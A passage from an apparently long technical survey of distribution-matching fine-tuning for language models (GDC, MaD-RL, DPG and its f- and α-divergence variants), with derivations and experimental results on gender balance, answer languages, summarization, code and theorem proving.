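| 1 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| 2 | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| 3 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 11.4% | 100% | 88.6% |
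| 5 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 37.7% |
| | Business and politics | 10.1% | 100% | 82.4% |
| 6 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

Every share moved toward its requirement, and the two that had to fall came within two points of it. None of the shares that had to rise reached its requirement. Science, the rarest topic, ended furthest below its requirement in both experiments that included it.

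The target itself may account for part of the shortfall. The search for λ used 20,000 samples and stopped once the total squared error was below 0.01, so a single share could be off by up to 10 percentage points. In the first experiment, the target could have contained only 40% women, which is close to the 36.7% the policy reached. The remaining gap comes from training the policy toward the target, which Khalifa and colleagues did with distributional policy gradients.

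GDC came closer to its requirements in a later test on a larger model. Smith and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B for children's stories about characters in eight professions and required equal numbers of male and female characters in each. Before training, only 18% of its stories about lawyers had a female lawyer. GDC removed about 81% of the imbalance. Their preferred method removed up to 94%, but moved the model further from its starting point. This method minimizes the squared difference from the required averages plus a KL penalty, so it doesn't need the coefficients, and in simulations it still removed most of the error with 1,000 requirements. Of six professions left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced.

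Smith and colleagues imposed a separate requirement for each profession. In the disco library, Kruszewski and colleagues fit one set of coefficients to the average over all prompts, which is a weaker requirement. Suppose the target is 50% women, but women are 10% of the engineers and 90% of the nurses a model describes. If users ask for both professions equally often, the average is already 50%, so λ = 0 and training changes nothing.

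### MaD-RL: rewards from observed shares

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, Meta, September 2026) instead makes the reward depend on the current share of each category in the policy's outputs. The categories don't overlap and can be, for example, the languages of the answers. For each prompt, the method samples a group of outputs, calculates the share of each category and compares these shares with the required ones.

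To turn this comparison into a reward, let P*(z) be the required share of category z, P(z) the policy's share, and D a divergence between the two sets of shares. If P(z) changes slightly, D changes by ∂D/∂P(z) times as much. Each output in category z therefore gets the reward

R(z) = −∂D/∂P(z) + constant.

With this reward, the plain policy gradient gives exactly the direction that lowers D fastest. The constant doesn't affect the expected gradient, because the shares always sum to one. Kulkarni and colleagues choose it so that the reward is zero when the shares match. They compare four divergences, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint M = (P* + P)/2. The last two columns give the reward for a category that should have a share of 50%.

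| Divergence | Reward R(z) | Current share 10% | Current share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared difference | P* − P | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Forward KL | P*/P − 1 | 4 | 49 |
| Reverse KL | log P* − log P | 1.61 | 3.91 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½(log M − log P) | 0.55 | 1.62 |

With the squared difference, the reward barely grows as the category becomes rarer. With forward KL, it grows without limit.

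Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with GRPO, which compares each output's reward with those of the other outputs for the same prompt. The model answered mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and solved programming problems from CodeContests in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. One target gave each language a fifth of the answers. The other excluded English and Chinese for mathematics, and Python and C++ for programming, and gave the remaining three languages a third each. In the main runs, the total reward was a weighted average of correctness and the distributional reward, with 55% to 90% of the weight on correctness.

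Training on correctness alone concentrated the answers in Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests. Every MaD-RL run with the even target ended closer to it than the best of these correctness-only runs. The target with excluded languages was harder, and the choice of divergence mattered more:

| Task | Distance from target, reverse KL | Distance from target, squared difference | Accuracy, MaD-RL | Accuracy, correctness only |
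|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0064 | 0.0218 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 0.0065 | 0.0291 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests | 0.0059 | 0.0949 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

The distances are median Jensen–Shannon divergences for the target with excluded languages. The accuracy ranges cover both targets and all four divergences. If the three permitted languages stayed evenly balanced, a distance of 0.006 would mean that just under 2% of answers used an excluded language, and a distance of 0.095 would mean that about 25% did.

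Matching the shares lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. Some loss is natural when the target moves answers away from the model's strongest languages. Since each policy chose which problems to answer in which language, the experiment can't separate this effect from a loss of skill within a language.

The best divergence also depended on the task. In a simpler test, the model had to name one of five valid answers, such as one of the five oceans, so correctness didn't depend on the category. Forward KL gave the closest match in every comparison on new prompts in this test. When the prompt didn't list the valid answers, the match was worse under every divergence, and between 9.8% and 24.4% of answers were invalid, depending on the divergence and the target.

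### What each method needs and guarantees

GDC and MaD-RL treat closeness to the reference model differently. GDC's target specifies the probability of every output, while MaD-RL's specifies only the total for each category. Suppose the categories in the toy example are y₁ and the other correct outputs, and each must have half the probability. MaD-RL's reward doesn't distinguish between (0.5, 0.275, 0.225, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), because both meet this requirement. MaD-RL therefore still has the degeneracy of plain reward maximization within each category.

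Kulkarni and colleagues add a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04, which favours the more varied distribution but also pulls the shares back toward their starting values. Smith and colleagues analyse this trade-off for their own objective, the squared difference plus a KL penalty. The optimum is still an exponential tilt of the starting model, so it preserves the ratios inside each category, but the shares miss the requirement by an amount that shrinks as the penalty's weight is reduced. MaD-RL with the squared difference has the same two terms, but it also has a correctness reward and GRPO's rescaling of rewards, so the result applies only approximately.

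The penalty also keeps the policy close to a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B rather than to the original model. The original answered almost entirely in English and Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages. GDC would need a similar first step here, since it can't reweight Hindi solutions that never appear in its samples.

| | GDC | MaD-RL |
|---|---|---|
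| Requirements | Averages of any computable features, which may overlap | Shares of categories that don't overlap |
| Before training | Samples from the reference model and a search for λ | A starting model that produces every required category |
| Where the shares apply | Over all outputs, or on average over prompts | Within each prompt |
| Closeness to the reference model | Part of the target | A separate penalty |
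| What the theory guarantees | The target is the closest distribution that meets the requirements | The reward lowers the divergence if the policy's true shares are known |

Neither guarantee covers the trained policy. GDC's policy can fall short of its target, as it did with the biographies. MaD-RL estimates each category's share from a small group of outputs (16 per prompt in the mathematics and programming tasks), and this biases every reward except the squared-difference one. If a category is missing from a group, no output in that group can earn the reward for producing it. If all 16 outputs fall into one category, they get the same distributional reward, which cancels out when GRPO compares them. In some runs, a required category fell below 2% of outputs.

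No direct comparison shows whether MaD-RL or GDC matches target shares more closely, because Kulkarni and colleagues tested MaD-RL only against its starting model and correctness-only training. MaD-RL suits a developer who mainly needs a set mix of categories for each prompt and already has a reward for correctness. A developer who also wants the rest of the model's behaviour to stay as it was should find GDC a better fit, since its target changes only what is needed to meet the requirements.

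## Distributional policy gradients

Distributional policy gradients (DPG) lower the forward KL using samples from the policy itself or from another model. Khalifa and colleagues used DPG to train their biography models.

### From cross-entropy to a weighted gradient

The derivation starts from the cross-entropy between the target and the policy:

CE(p, π) = −Σ p(y) · log π(y)

Cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the target. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so the two have the same gradient:

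∇KL(p‖π) = −Σ p(y) · ∇log π(y) = −E_p[ ∇log π(y) ]

With samples from p, following this gradient would be ordinary supervised training, which raises the log-probability of each sample. DPG has no such samples, so it draws from a proposal distribution q and corrects for the difference by importance sampling:

∇KL(p‖π) = −E_q[ (p(y)/q(y)) · ∇log π(y) ]

Writing p(y) as P(y)/Z gives the form that the algorithm uses:

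∇KL(p‖π) = −(1/Z) · E_q[ (P(y)/q(y)) · ∇log π(y) ]

With a single target distribution, 1/Z multiplies every update by the same number, so a developer can absorb it into the learning rate.

### The training loop

The simplest proposal is the current policy, which changes with every update. Khalifa and colleagues instead keep a separate proposal and replace it only when the policy has come closer to the target than the proposal is. Their algorithm, KL-adaptive DPG, has five steps:

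1. Start with two copies of the reference model, one as the policy π and one as the proposal q.
2. Draw a batch of texts from q.
3. For each text y, move the policy's parameters in the direction ∇log π(y), by the learning rate times P(y)/q(y).
4. Estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q) from the samples. If KL(p‖π) is smaller, replace q with a copy of π.
5. Return to step 2, and keep π when training ends.

The comparison in step 4 doesn't require Z, because

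KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖π) = (1/Z) · E_q[ (P(y)/q(y)) · log( π(y)/q(y) ) ],

and only the sign matters. A proposal closer to the target gives more even weights, so each sample is more useful. The rule also limits the damage from a bad update: if the policy gets worse, the next batch still comes from the better model. Khalifa and colleagues found that training converged faster with the adaptive rule than without it. The price is a second model in memory.

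### Weights and rewards in the toy example

At the start of training, every correct output in the toy example has weight p(y)/a(y) = 2 and every wrong output has weight 0. REINFORCE with the check as its reward uses weights of 1 and 0, so the first update has the same expected direction under both methods. The two methods give different updates once the policy has changed.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per output, and it exponentiates and normalizes these scores to get probabilities. Suppose also that it currently produces y₂ 80% of the time, and that training uses outputs sampled from the policy itself. The last two columns of the table give the expected change in each output's score, before multiplying by the learning rate.

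| Output | Policy π(y) | Target p(y) | Weight p(y)/π(y) | Reward | Change under DPG | Change under REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | +0.15 | +0.003 |
| y₂ | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.36 | +0.040 |
| y₃ | 0.10 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 1 | +0.26 | +0.005 |
| y₄ | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.029 |
| y₅ | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.019 |

REINFORCE gives all correct outputs the same reward, so y₂, which the policy samples most often, gains most. DPG gives each sample of y₂ a smaller weight than a sample of y₁ or y₃. Under DPG, the expected change in an output's score is p(y) − π(y), which lowers y₂'s score and is zero for every output once the policy matches the target.

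The weight p(y)/π(y) is a pseudo-reward. It takes the place of the reward in the gradient, but training doesn't maximize it, because its average under the policy is Σ p(y) = 1 for every policy that covers the target. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, use the gradient to explain how this differs from maximizing a reward. When a reward depends on the policy, the gradient of its average has an extra term for the change in the reward. DPG leaves this term out. In KL-penalized training the term averages to zero, so that method does maximize its reward. Minimizing other divergences from the target gives other pseudo-rewards.

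### Noisy gradients

DPG's main difficulty is high variance. Its gradient estimates are right on average, but they can differ widely between batches when p(y)/q(y) is large for some outputs. If the toy policy gave y₁ a probability of 0.001, y₁ would appear about once in 1,000 samples, with a weight of 200. Most small batches would not contain y₁, and the occasional batch that did would produce a very large update.

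A rare requirement causes the same problem from the first step. If one text in 10,000 passes the check, it has a weight of 10,000 and the others have zero. Long texts also make the weights more extreme, because the ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the target gives each of 40 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the proposal does, the text's weight is about 45.

Reinforcement learning has a standard remedy, a baseline, which is a number subtracted from every reward. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because E_π[∇log π(y)] = 0. The usual baseline is the policy's average reward. In DPG the average of P(y)/π(y) under the policy is Z, so Korbak and colleagues subtract Z. Unlike an average reward, Z stays the same throughout training, which means that estimates from all batches can go into one running average. When the samples come from a separate proposal,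 the baseline needs an importance weight too, and the factor in front of ∇log π(y) becomes

P(y)/q(y) − Z · π(y)/q(y).

Dividing by Z gives (p(y) − π(y))/q(y), which is positive for outputs the policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. Its average absolute value is twice the total variation distance between the policy and the target, so it also measures progress.

In the table above, the baseline subtracts 1 from each weight, changing them from 4, 0.55, 3.6, 0 and 0 to 3, −0.45, 2.6, −1 and −1. Sampling y₂ now lowers the probability of y₂, and sampling a wrong answer, which previously had no effect, lowers the probability of that answer. The variance of a one-sample gradient falls from 2.92 to 1.55. The baseline helps most when the policy matches the target, because every weight is then zero and the policy stays where it is. Without the baseline, every weight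 would be 1, and the policy would keep moving at random around the target.

A baseline doesn't prevent extreme weights, so Kruszewski and colleagues also clip them. In the forward-KL case, they cap p(y)/π(y) − 1 at 10. An output with a target probability of 0.20 and a policy probability of 0.001 then gets a weight of 10 instead of 199. This biases the gradient against outputs that have far too little probability under the policy, so their probability rises more slowly. The cap has no effect once the policy gives every output at least one eleventh of its target probability. Without clipping, training was unstable for divergences near the forward KL. Clipping also let them sample from the policy directly, without keeping a second model in memory.

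Kruszewski and colleagues also never let the estimate of Z fall below 0.0001. Computing p(y) requires dividing by Z, and if almost no samples pass the check, the estimate can be close to zero, which makes the weights enormous.

### Experiments with the baseline

Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with GPT-2 small, generating texts of 40 tokens. Six tasks set a requirement for every text. Two required a specific word ("amazing" or "WikiLeaks"), two required a word from a list about science or politics, and two required positive or negative sentiment according to a classifier. The other four tasks used the version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on biographies. One required half of the texts to mention women, one required each of four topics to appear in 25% of texts, and two required half of the texts to mention women and all of them to cover a given topic.

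They compared four methods on the six tasks with a check: KL-adaptive DPG, the same algorithm with the baseline, REINFORCE, and KL-penalized reinforcement learning. The table leaves out REINFORCE, which passed the check every time but moved extremely far from the original model, with KL(π‖a) between 65 and 117. Many of its texts repeated the same few words.

| Required in every text | Passing, KL-penalized | Passing, DPG | Passing, DPG with baseline | KL(p‖π), DPG | KL(p‖π), DPG with baseline |
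|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 82% | 65% | 69% | 2.57 | 2.10 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 68% | 75% | 77% | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Science word | 100% | 52% | 54% | 2.27 | 1.78 |
| Politics word | 100% | 58% | 49% | 2.70 | 2.01 |
| Positive sentiment | 98% | 59% | 60% | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Negative sentiment | 95% | 52% | 51% | 1.72 | 1.66 |

The baseline brought the policy closer to the target on all six tasks, though only slightly for sentiment. Texts from the target always pass a check. The baseline raised the policy's passing rate on four tasks and lowered it on two, and between 23% and 51% of the policy's texts still failed.

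KL-penalized training passed the check more often than DPG on five of the six tasks, but it also moved further from the original model than necessary. On the four word-list and sentiment tasks, the filtered model's divergence from the original was between 2.1 and 2.8, while the KL-penalized policies ended at about 6. Korbak and colleagues had set the penalty to adjust itself toward a divergence of 6, so a different setting might have produced a better balance. On the same four tasks, DPG stayed close to the original but failed the check about half the time.

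The biography experiments compared only two methods, DPG with and without the baseline. When the target was 50% women, training without the baseline brought the share of women closer to 50% but raised the forward KL between the target and the policy from 0.39 to 0.74. Training with the baseline lowered it from 0.39 to 0.33. On the four-topic task, the forward KL rose from 0.40 to 0.53 without the baseline and fell to 0.30 with it.

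On the two mixed tasks, the baseline lowered the estimated divergence from the target from 1.52 to 1.41 in one case and raised it from 0.24 to 0.87 in the other. These estimates are doubtful, because they put the original model's divergence from the two targets at only 0.20 and 0.00. A model that covers a topic in fewer than a fifth of its texts must diverge by at least log 5 ≈ 1.6 from a target that always covers it. The divergence estimates also use importance sampling, so they can fail for the same reason as the gradients. Across all ten tasks, the baseline lowered the estimated divergence from the target on nine and kept the policy closer to the original model on all ten.

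The baseline mattered most with small batches. On the "amazing" task with 256 texts per batch, DPG reached a 50% passing rate after about one million samples with the baseline, but never reached it without the baseline. With the baseline and batches of 2,048 texts, reaching 50% took about four million samples, so by making small batches workable, the lower variance also allowed training with fewer samples. The baseline also reduced gradient variance when measured directly on two tasks, with three runs each.

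### A separate target for each prompt

The experiments so far had no prompts, so each policy had one target and one normalizing constant Z. With prompts, each prompt c has its own score P_c(y), target p_c(y) and normalizing constant Z_c.

*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extends DPG to conditional models, where each prompt has its own target distribution. Its method, conditional DPG, trains a single policy toward all the targets by minimizing the cross-entropy averaged over prompts.

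The learning rate can no longer absorb Z_c, because it differs between prompts. Suppose the reference model passes the check half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another. If training leaves out Z_c, the easy prompt counts 50 times as much as the hard one. Conditional DPG therefore estimates Z_c for each prompt:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, and several outputs from the policy for each prompt.
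2. For each prompt, average P_c(y)/π(y | c) over its outputs to estimate Z_c.
3. Shuffle all the outputs, and update the policy on each with the weight P_c(y) / (Z_c · π(y | c)).

The experiments each used 32 prompts, with 64 outputs per prompt for code and 32 for translation and summarization. Because the estimate of Z_c comes from the same outputs, the weights for each prompt average to about one. If only one of 64 outputs passes, its weight is about 64, however rare such outputs are. If none pass, the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

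Korbak and colleagues compared conditional DPG with REINFORCE, KL-penalized reinforcement learning and a version of DPG that used one shared Z for all prompts. In the translation test, the language model T5-small had to write English number words as digits in its French translations, such as "2" instead of "deux". Conditional DPG raised the share of translations that did this from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. REINFORCE met the requirement by filling its translations with long strings of digits, while the KL-penalized policy barely changed.

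The summarization experiment used T5-small on news articles. A summary passed if it contained at least four named entities, such as people, places or organizations, all of which appeared in the article. Only conditional DPG steadily approached the target. Its summaries named more entities, a larger share of those entities came from the article, and the summaries overlapped more with human-written ones, although training used no human-written summaries. REINFORCE also added entities, but many were irrelevant or invented. The check covers only names, so a summary that names the right people but misstates what they did would still pass.

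For code, GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, completed Python functions from their names and arguments. Conditional DPG increased the share that compiled from about 40% to 65%. The original model also violated Python's style guide about four times per function, and conditional DPG reduced these violations in a separate run. Its functions stayed about as long and complex as the original model's. REINFORCE learned to write shorter functions, which have less room for errors, and the KL-penalized policy wrote simple, highly repetitive ones. Compiling only requires correct syntax, so the higher compilation rate doesn't show that the functions worked.

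Estimating Z_c separately helped much more for summaries than for code. In summarization, the shared-Z version did worse on every measure and began to move away from the target halfway through training. On the compilation task, the shared-Z version came close to conditional DPG. Korbak and colleagues attribute this difference to Z_c varying more between news articles than between function signatures.

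### Fixed samples and filtered fine-tuning

DPG becomes a familiar method if the proposal is always the reference model and the developer draws samples only once. For the filtered model, P(y)/a(y) = v(y), so every passing sample has the same weight and every failing sample has weight zero. Suppose K of N samples pass. The estimate of Z is then K/N, and the gradient is

−(1/N) · Σ (v(y)/Z) · ∇log π(y) = −(1/K) · Σ ∇log π(y), with the second sum over passing samples.

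This is the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the samples that pass, a method Kruszewski and colleagues call rejection sampling fine-tuning. For a tilted target, the same substitution gives the weighted supervised training that Shu and colleagues use.

When the model is conditioned on prompts, the match is exact only if every prompt has the same total weight. Pooling all passing samples weights each prompt in proportion to its success rate, so easy prompts count the most.

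Filtered fine-tuning has no extreme weights and doesn't need an estimate of Z, but it works less well for rare outputs because the reference model generates few examples of them. DPG can take later samples from the improved policy, whose outputs pass the filter more often, but the weights then become uneven, which raises the variance again. GFlowNet losses can also train the policy on samples that its current version didn't generate.

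### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start from a fully masked text and can fill in its tokens in any order. Computing the exact probability of a text would require averaging over all orders, which takes too much computation. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts forward-KL training to these models, with the tilted distribution as the target. Its method, DMPO, computes importance weights using the order in which an earlier copy of the model filled in each sample, then applies them to the usual training loss for predicting masked tokens. The weights don't depend on the current policy, so DMPO can reuse a batch for up to 24 updates.

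DMPO also needed a baseline, without which the model didn't improve on Sudoku puzzles when batches were small. One of the baselines that worked has the same form as the off-policy baseline from 2022. With outputs of 256 tokens, DMPO raised the Sudoku accuracy of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 6% to 64%, while the best earlier reinforcement learning method reached 24%. On two mathematics benchmarks, DMPO beat earlier methods by less than one percentage point. It reached only about 25% on Sudoku when it started from either of two versions of LLaDA that had already had further training.

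## How the choice of divergence changes the result

The choice of divergence influences which errors remain after training. Errors remain in practice because a network may be unable to represent the target, which is called misspecification, and because developers stop training before it reaches the minimum. If the policy could match the target exactly and training reached the minimum, every divergence in this section would give the same result, since each is zero when the policy equals the target and positive otherwise.

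### Ranking imperfect policies

Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five-output example. The balanced policy keeps the correct outputs in their original ratios but is wrong 7% of the time. The lopsided policy is wrong only 2% of the time, but 88% of its outputs are y₃.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced policy | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
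| Lopsided policy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The next table gives the distance of each policy from its target. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

| Measure | Balanced policy | Lopsided policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, filtered model | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Total variation, filtered model | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Reverse KL, tilted distribution with β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
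| Reverse KL, tilted distribution with β = 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.93 |

The lopsided policy is closer only in the last row, even though the tilted distribution at β = 0.05 is almost identical to the filtered model. Wrong outputs are so improbable under this tilted target that each percentage point of probability a policy gives them adds about 0.20 to the reverse KL. The lopsided policy gives them five points less, which outweighs the effect of its distorted ratios. The order of the two policies reverses at β ≈ 0.064.

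Dymetman also trains a policy that can't represent its target. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens are the same, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The reference model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which generates the last token from the middle token alone, so the last token can't depend directly on the first.

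A bigram policy that is always correct can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. If a middle token could follow two different first tokens, the policy would have to end the sequence correctly for both without knowing which came first. It therefore has to give up either correctness or variety:

- The policy with the lowest forward KL keeps all nine sequences but is correct only 39% of the time. Its forward KL is 1.02.
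- KL-penalized training at β = 0.2 puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on a single sequence. With still stronger tilts, the forward KL rises to about 6.3.

Minimizing forward KL barely improves on the reference model here. If the reference model were uniform, the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL would also be uniform over all 27 sequences, so training would change nothing.

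Misspecification explains why KL-penalized training would reduce the policy to three sequences, but not why it reduces the policy to one. A policy that produces the three repeated-token sequences in their original ratios is also always correct, and it is closer to the reference model than a policy that produces only one of them. It therefore scores higher on the KL-penalized objective, so the collapse to one sequence comes from gradient ascent failing to reach the optimum.

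Dymetman finds the same problem even when the policy can represent the target. With a strong tilt, a policy without the bigram restriction still collapsed when training started from the reference model, but it collapsed much less when training started from a policy trained with a moderate tilt. A divergence can therefore affect the result by changing the path training takes, as well as by changing where the minimum is.

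### f-divergences and f-DPG

The forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence all belong to the family of f-divergences. Each is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y) · f( π(y)/p(y) ) + f′(∞) · π(p = 0).

The sum covers outputs with nonzero probability under the target, and π(p = 0) is the policy's total probability for all other outputs. The constant f′(∞) is the limit of the slope of f as its argument goes to infinity, and it sets the penalty for the probability that the policy places on those other outputs.

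Go and colleagues proved that one formula gives the gradient for the whole family:

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′( π(y)/p(y) ) · ∇log π(y) ].

The formula holds if the policy gives nonzero probability to every output that the target can produce, as ordinary language models do. For each of these outputs, the gradient of p(y) · f(π(y)/p(y)) is f′(π(y)/p(y)) · ∇π(y) by the chain rule, and ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y). For outputs with target probability zero, the same steps give f′(∞) in place of f′(π(y)/p(y)). Summing over all outputs gives an average over samples from the policy.

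The f-DPG algorithm is a policy gradient method with the pseudo-reward −f′(π(y)/p(y)). Changing f leaves the rest of the training loop the same. Forward KL gives DPG, and reverse KL to a tilted distribution gives KL-penalized reinforcement learning. The f-divergences also lead to variants of trajectory balance, a GFlowNet loss.

The pseudo-rewards in the table include a baseline that makes them zero when π(y) = p(y), except the one for total variation, which is discontinuous there. The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the table is the sum of the two KL divergences to the midpoint, which is twice the average used for MaD-RL.

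| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | If p(y) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | p/π − 1 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | t · log t | log(p/π) | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½·\|1 − t\| | ½ if p > π, −½ if p < π | −½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | t · log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log(½(1 + p/π)) | −0.69 |

In the toy example, the filtered model gives y₁ a probability of 0.20. A sample of y₁ gets the following pseudo-rewards, depending on how often the policy produces it:

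| Divergence | π(y₁) = 0.001 | π(y₁) = 0.05 | π(y₁) = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 199 | 3 | −0.75 |
| Reverse KL | 5.30 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4.61 | 0.92 | −0.47 |

When the policy has almost stopped producing y₁, forward KL gives y₁ by far the largest pseudo-reward. The average per sample, after multiplying by the probability of sampling y₁, is about 0.20, compared with about 0.005 for reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon and 0.0005 for total variation. Forward KL therefore restores such an output fastest, but through rare, very large updates. The other three divergences give steadier updates that restore it more slowly.

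### The 2023 comparison

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, most of them with GPT-2 small:

- One task tilted the model toward positive sentiment, with β = 0.1.
- Eight tasks required one of four words, with either the filtered model or a tilted distribution as the target. The words ranged from "amazing", which appeared in about one text in 1,000, to "WikiLeaks", in about 8 per million.
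- Two tasks set distributional constraints, one on gender in biographies and one on how favourably the model wrote about Muslims.
- The last two repeated the summarization and code-compilation tests from conditional DPG.

On the sentiment task, training with reverse KL achieved by far the lowest reverse KL but failed to reduce the other three divergences. It also produced the most positive and least varied texts. The other three objectives each reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

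On the word tasks, training with forward KL gave worse results than every other objective tested, even when the results were measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suggest that its noisy pseudo-rewards may be the cause. They couldn't train with reverse KL when the target was a filtered model, so on those tasks Jensen–Shannon and total variation gave the better results.

Forward KL also ended up furthest from the target on the biography task, which required half of the texts to be about women and all of them to be about science. Reverse KL came closest, though its texts were apparently less varied. For summaries, Jensen–Shannon again came closer to the target than forward KL.

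Total variation did poorly on the task about religious groups. A classifier gave the original model's texts about Muslims an average rating of 0.385 and its texts about Christians 0.568, and the target distribution raised the average for Muslims to 0.568. The policy started close to this target, where total variation still gives every sample a pseudo-reward of ½ or −½, so its updates stayed noisy. Averaged over the four objectives, training raised the ratio of the Muslim rating to the Christian rating from 0.68 to 0.80.

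When Go and colleagues increased model size from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters on the sentiment task, sentiment scores rose under every objective, but the objectives still ranked in broadly the same order.

Another experiment used a target that the policy could represent exactly: a pretrained model with the same architecture. Forward KL still lagged, and its pseudo-rewards were highly variable. Reverse KL lost variety early in training and later recovered it. Misspecification can't explain either result, so at least some of the differences between objectives come from training itself. Larger batches reduced forward KL's noise, but forward KL still did worse than the other objectives on the "amazing" task.

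Go and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence as a reasonable default. Its pseudo-reward grows only logarithmically for missing outputs and never falls below −0.69, so neither missing nor wrong outputs dominate the gradient. These models are all small by current standards, and the tasks mostly concern the wording and topics of short texts, not reasoning.

### α-divergences

Reverse KL to a filtered model is infinite for any ordinary language model. The filtered model gives wrong texts zero probability, but the softmax over next tokens never gives a token exactly zero, so an ordinary model gives every wrong text some probability. A policy that is wrong once in a billion outputs therefore has the same infinite reverse KL as one that is wrong half the time.

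KL-penalized training avoids the infinity by softening the target. Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered model as the target and change the divergence to an α-divergence:

D_α(π‖p) = [ 1 − Σ π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α) ] / ( α(1 − α) ), for α between 0 and 1.

Wrong outputs add nothing to the sum in the α-divergence because they have p(y) = 0. The sum is never negative, so the divergence can't exceed 1/(α(1 − α)). The divergence approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. At α = 0.5, it is proportional to the squared Hellinger distance.

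Kruszewski and colleagues split this divergence into two parts. Let μ be the policy's share of correct outputs and π₊ the policy conditioned on being correct. Then

D_α(π‖p) = (1 − μ^α) / ( α(1 − α) ) + μ^α · D_α(π₊‖p).

The first term penalizes wrong outputs, and the second penalizes the wrong mix of correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit for any policy that is sometimes wrong, while the second stays finite as long as the policy covers the correct outputs. Minimizing the divergence then becomes almost the same as maximizing the share of correct outputs.

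In the toy example, α determines which of the two imperfect policies has the lower divergence. At α = 0.5, the divergence is 0.14 for the balanced policy and 0.76 for the lopsided one. At α = 0.99, it is 7.00 for the balanced policy and 2.63 for the lopsided one. The order reverses near α = 0.92.

### α-DPG

Applying the f-DPG theorem to this divergence gives the pseudo-reward

R(y) = [ (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1 ] / (1 − α).

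Kruszewski and colleagues drop the constant factor 1/(1 − α) and cap the result:

R̂(y) = min( (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10 ).

The method then subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt from each output's pseudo-reward. The ratio p(y)/π(y) at which the cap applies rises from 11 at α = 0 to 121 at α = 0.5 and 11¹⁰ at α = 0.9, so the cap matters only for low values of α.

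The table gives R̂ for the toy policy that produces y₂ 80% of the time:

| Output | p/π | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| y₂ | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.06 | −0.001 |
| y₃ | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| y₄, y₅ | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0, the method is DPG with a cap. As α rises, the rewards for correct outputs become more similar, because any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1. At α = 0.999, every correct output gets a reward of almost 0 and every wrong one gets −1, as in REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. A developer can therefore use one parameter to move between covering the target and maximizing the share of correct outputs.

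### Theorem proving in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks them automatically. Theorem proving suits this comparison because one valid proof per theorem is enough. A developer can generate hundreds of attempts and discard the failures, so a model that tries different approaches may solve theorems that a more accurate but repetitive model misses.

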